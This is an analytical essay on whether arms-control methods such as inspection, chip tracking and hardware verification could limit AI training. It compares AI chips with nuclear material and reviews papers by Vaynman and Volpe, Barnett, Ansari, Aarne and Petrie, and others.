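*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined whether outsiders can tell the military uses of 24 military technologies from their civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use each technology. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has a narrow range of uses, so inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and many states have accepted inspections.

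Agreement is hardest when a technology fails both tests, as drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites do. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the treaty banning biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

A technology can also move into the dead zone. The first satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the 1980s armies and companies depended on satellites for many tasks, and a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

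Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, though they expected most of the technologies they excluded to fail both tests. AI chips seem to fail both. Their civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, because the same chip can answer customers' questions or search for flaws in an enemy's software, and the data centre looks the same from outside in either case. Data centres also hold trade secrets and sometimes military data, so an inspector could learn far more than a treaty requires.

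The first test becomes easier if states limit the size of training runs, whatever their purpose, because inspectors would then only have to distinguish large training runs from other computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That result came from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tried the method on operators who disguise their work. The second test remains a problem, because inspectors would still be entering buildings that hold other people's secrets.

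| | Fissile material | Nuclear warheads | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Few large plants | Weapons programmes of nine countries | Few factories, mostly TSMC's |
| Ease of detection | Plants are conspicuous, small quantities are not | Low, since warheads are small and sit in secret military stores | Large clusters are conspicuous, a few dozen chips are not |
| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | Decades, with maintenance | Several years, while newer chips overtake them |
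| Civilian use | Mostly power and research | None | Throughout the economy |
| Can the owner copy the dangerous product? | No, each bomb needs more material | No | Not the chips, but the models trained on them |

The last row matters most because there is no way to account for a model as inspectors can for nuclear material. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, and international inspectors later compared its production records with the uranium that remained. Training a model creates many copies, because developers run it on many chips at once and save versions along the way. Barnett adds that someone might also reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the chips give off.

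### The regime Barnett analyses

Barnett's *The Closing Window* asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided that they had to. He builds on a treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments ban training runs above a set number of FLOP. People may go on using existing models.
2. Owners move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres.
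3. Monitoring equipment checks that the chips are not doing banned training and that nobody has tampered with them.
4. Officials track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
5. Governments restrict research that would weaken the ban, such as work on training with less compute or across scattered clusters.
6. Each country lets its rivals verify all of this.

The regime has to restrict research because better methods could let small, unmonitored clusters match large training runs. Suppose the rules leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, such a cluster performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a five-hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP run. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the small cluster could match the large run after a little under six years of progress. At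 the highest estimate, 60-fold, it would take about 18 months.

The higher rate may be more relevant here, because the small cluster would only be matching what somebody had already done. Joining many small clusters would shorten the time further. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

Limits on AI research would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests tracking the fairly small number of people able to advance frontier AI and interviewing them regularly. Some of these researchers could move to a country that refuses to take part, and AI systems may eventually do much of the research themselves.

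Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make the regime unworkable or much more costly, and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that become dangerous when they run for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate without people |
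| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across scattered clusters; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways of defeating chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; weak enforcement |

All five developments in the top row involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Chips can still be counted in principle, though Barnett writes elsewhere in the paper that their wide spread might also be effectively irreversible. Smuggling has already made counting harder. If a tenth of the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate ended up in one hidden cluster, that cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about six weeks.

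These ratings are Barnett's own judgement. He accepts that nobody can say where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning could justify almost any restriction, since no evidence could show that it came too soon. But his recommendations are more modest. He wants governments to track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop monitoring equipment, learn more about what AI companies are building, and talk to China.

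He also recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and renting them computing power instead, which would keep chips in large data centres that inspectors can find. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 gives Chinese companies the opposite incentive. If they can't rent chips in Malaysia, some will probably try harder to get chips they can keep in China, where American officials are less able to see them.

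A larger weakness is the assumption that existing models are safe enough to leave in use. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. If a current model could already do this, a ban on large training runs would come too late.

### What the hardware could prove

A location check is the simplest new tool. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than the speed of light, c, so a chip that replies within t seconds is at most c × t/2 from the server. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip.

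Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check would help against smuggling, but a chip in Malaysia would pass it even if its user was in Beijing.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require them on controlled chips before export. Sellers would also have had to report signs of diversion or tampering.

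Nvidia has preferred a voluntary approach. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that also uses reply times to locate chips, and that it would be available first on Blackwell chips. Honest customers could use it to show where their chips were, but a smuggler would not install it.

If one government imposes a check on another's computers, the second may see it as a weapon, even if the check only reports a location. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip and cited American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

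Ansari rated 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use, drawing on published research. These are some of the main ones.

| Measure | What it could establish or do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Show that a site is doing large-scale computing | Usable now for rough detection |
| Physical inspection | Show what hardware a site contains | Usable now |
| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
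| Chip registry | Record who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | Measure how much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Show how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Built-in off-switches | Stop a chip whose permission has expired | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Let a training run start only if several parties agree | Speculative |

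The measures that a treaty would need most are among the least mature. The H100 already counts its own operations, for example, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and software can access them too easily for inspectors to rely on them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A treaty that depended on them might have to wait five and a half to eight years. By then, better methods could have greatly reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model, and chip production might be less concentrated.

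Rival governments would also have to trust the equipment. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how governments might trust an added security processor that checks what an AI chip does. For example, each side could supply its own processor for the same device, and the device would lock if their results differed. Neither side could then cheat through a hidden flaw in its own processor, but both would still need to trust the casing around the two processors. Petrie helped develop this technology, so he may be more optimistic about it than most.

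Aarne and Petrie also propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory has secretly altered n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 0.1 per cent for one altered device, 63 per cent for 1,000 and more than 99.9 per cent for 10,000. Sampling could therefore catch a state that altered enough chips to train a frontier model in secret, but probably not one that altered a single chip to copy a model out of a monitored data centre. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device might be enough for that.

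### Is AI too general to limit?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole comparison with weapons. Their paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argues that treaties work by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal document, plan a phishing attack and help design a protein without any change an inspector could see. They also expect China to sign an agreement, break it and gain from American compliance. They disclose that Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing the counting argument and that they then edited the section.

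They are right that inspectors can't judge a model's purpose by looking at the hardware, but they go too far in claiming that computing power can't be inspected or capped. Their alternative is for the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and other inputs, including "the chips already in the wild". That also requires knowing where the chips are. One reasonable defence is that export controls need the cooperation of sellers and allies, while a treaty would need access to Chinese data centres.

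Their historical evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Germany broke the limits placed on its forces after the First World War, as Dodge and Hochberg say, but other governments knew and failed to act. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the inspections of Germany had worked while they lasted. Better monitoring would not have helped, because these governments were unwilling to act on violations they already knew about.

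Three years earlier, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre accepted that AI is too general for a complete military ban, which they compared to banning industrialisation in the nineteenth century. But states did regulate particular industrial products, such as poison gas and exploding bullets, with varying success. Lamberth and Scharre think states could limit particular uses of AI in the same way.

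A limit on weapons has to cover something that others can observe. If only software separates a legal weapon from a banned one, an army can install the banned version after the inspectors leave. States worried about swarms of small armed drones could therefore ban all such drones, whether or not they used AI. They could also agree on how unmanned warships should behave near other vessels, though a navy could still change a ship's behaviour with a software update.

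This answers part of the objection. Lamberth and Scharre also argue that states most readily give up weapons with little military value, so the most useful applications of AI will be the hardest to limit. There are also some important applications that other countries cannot observe. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can see inside the other's command system, so the commitment depends almost entirely on each side's own interest in keeping it.

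### Who would have to agree

Checking compliance with a cap on training depends on control of chips. Inspectors could start from a short list of factories and follow the chips to a limited number of large data centres. Lamberth and Scharre add that restrictions on large-scale compute can tolerate some leakage, because a cheat has to gather many chips in one place before they are much use for training.

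Today's export controls are not such a system, and they may make one harder to build. Smuggled chips lack the sales records that inspectors would use, and the controls give China more reason to build chip factories that foreigners can't visit. A treaty with China would also almost certainly have to limit training by American companies, which the controls don't do.

Both governments would therefore have to decide on restraint before the chips could help them verify it. Barnett considers a refusal to accept inspection reversible, because leaders who reject it now might accept it if they came to fear a disaster. But they could act on that change only if most of the chips were still traceable and nobody had yet released a catastrophically dangerous model.

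A country may also gain from being open to inspection. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. But they also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe point out that West Germany could show this without exposing the rest of its forces, which would be harder in a data centre with many users.

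The INF Treaty needed a political change as well as a technical one. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their military's secrecy did more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The sensor at the missile factory then let both sides check compliance with the treaty's limits without giving up more secrecy than they were willing to lose.
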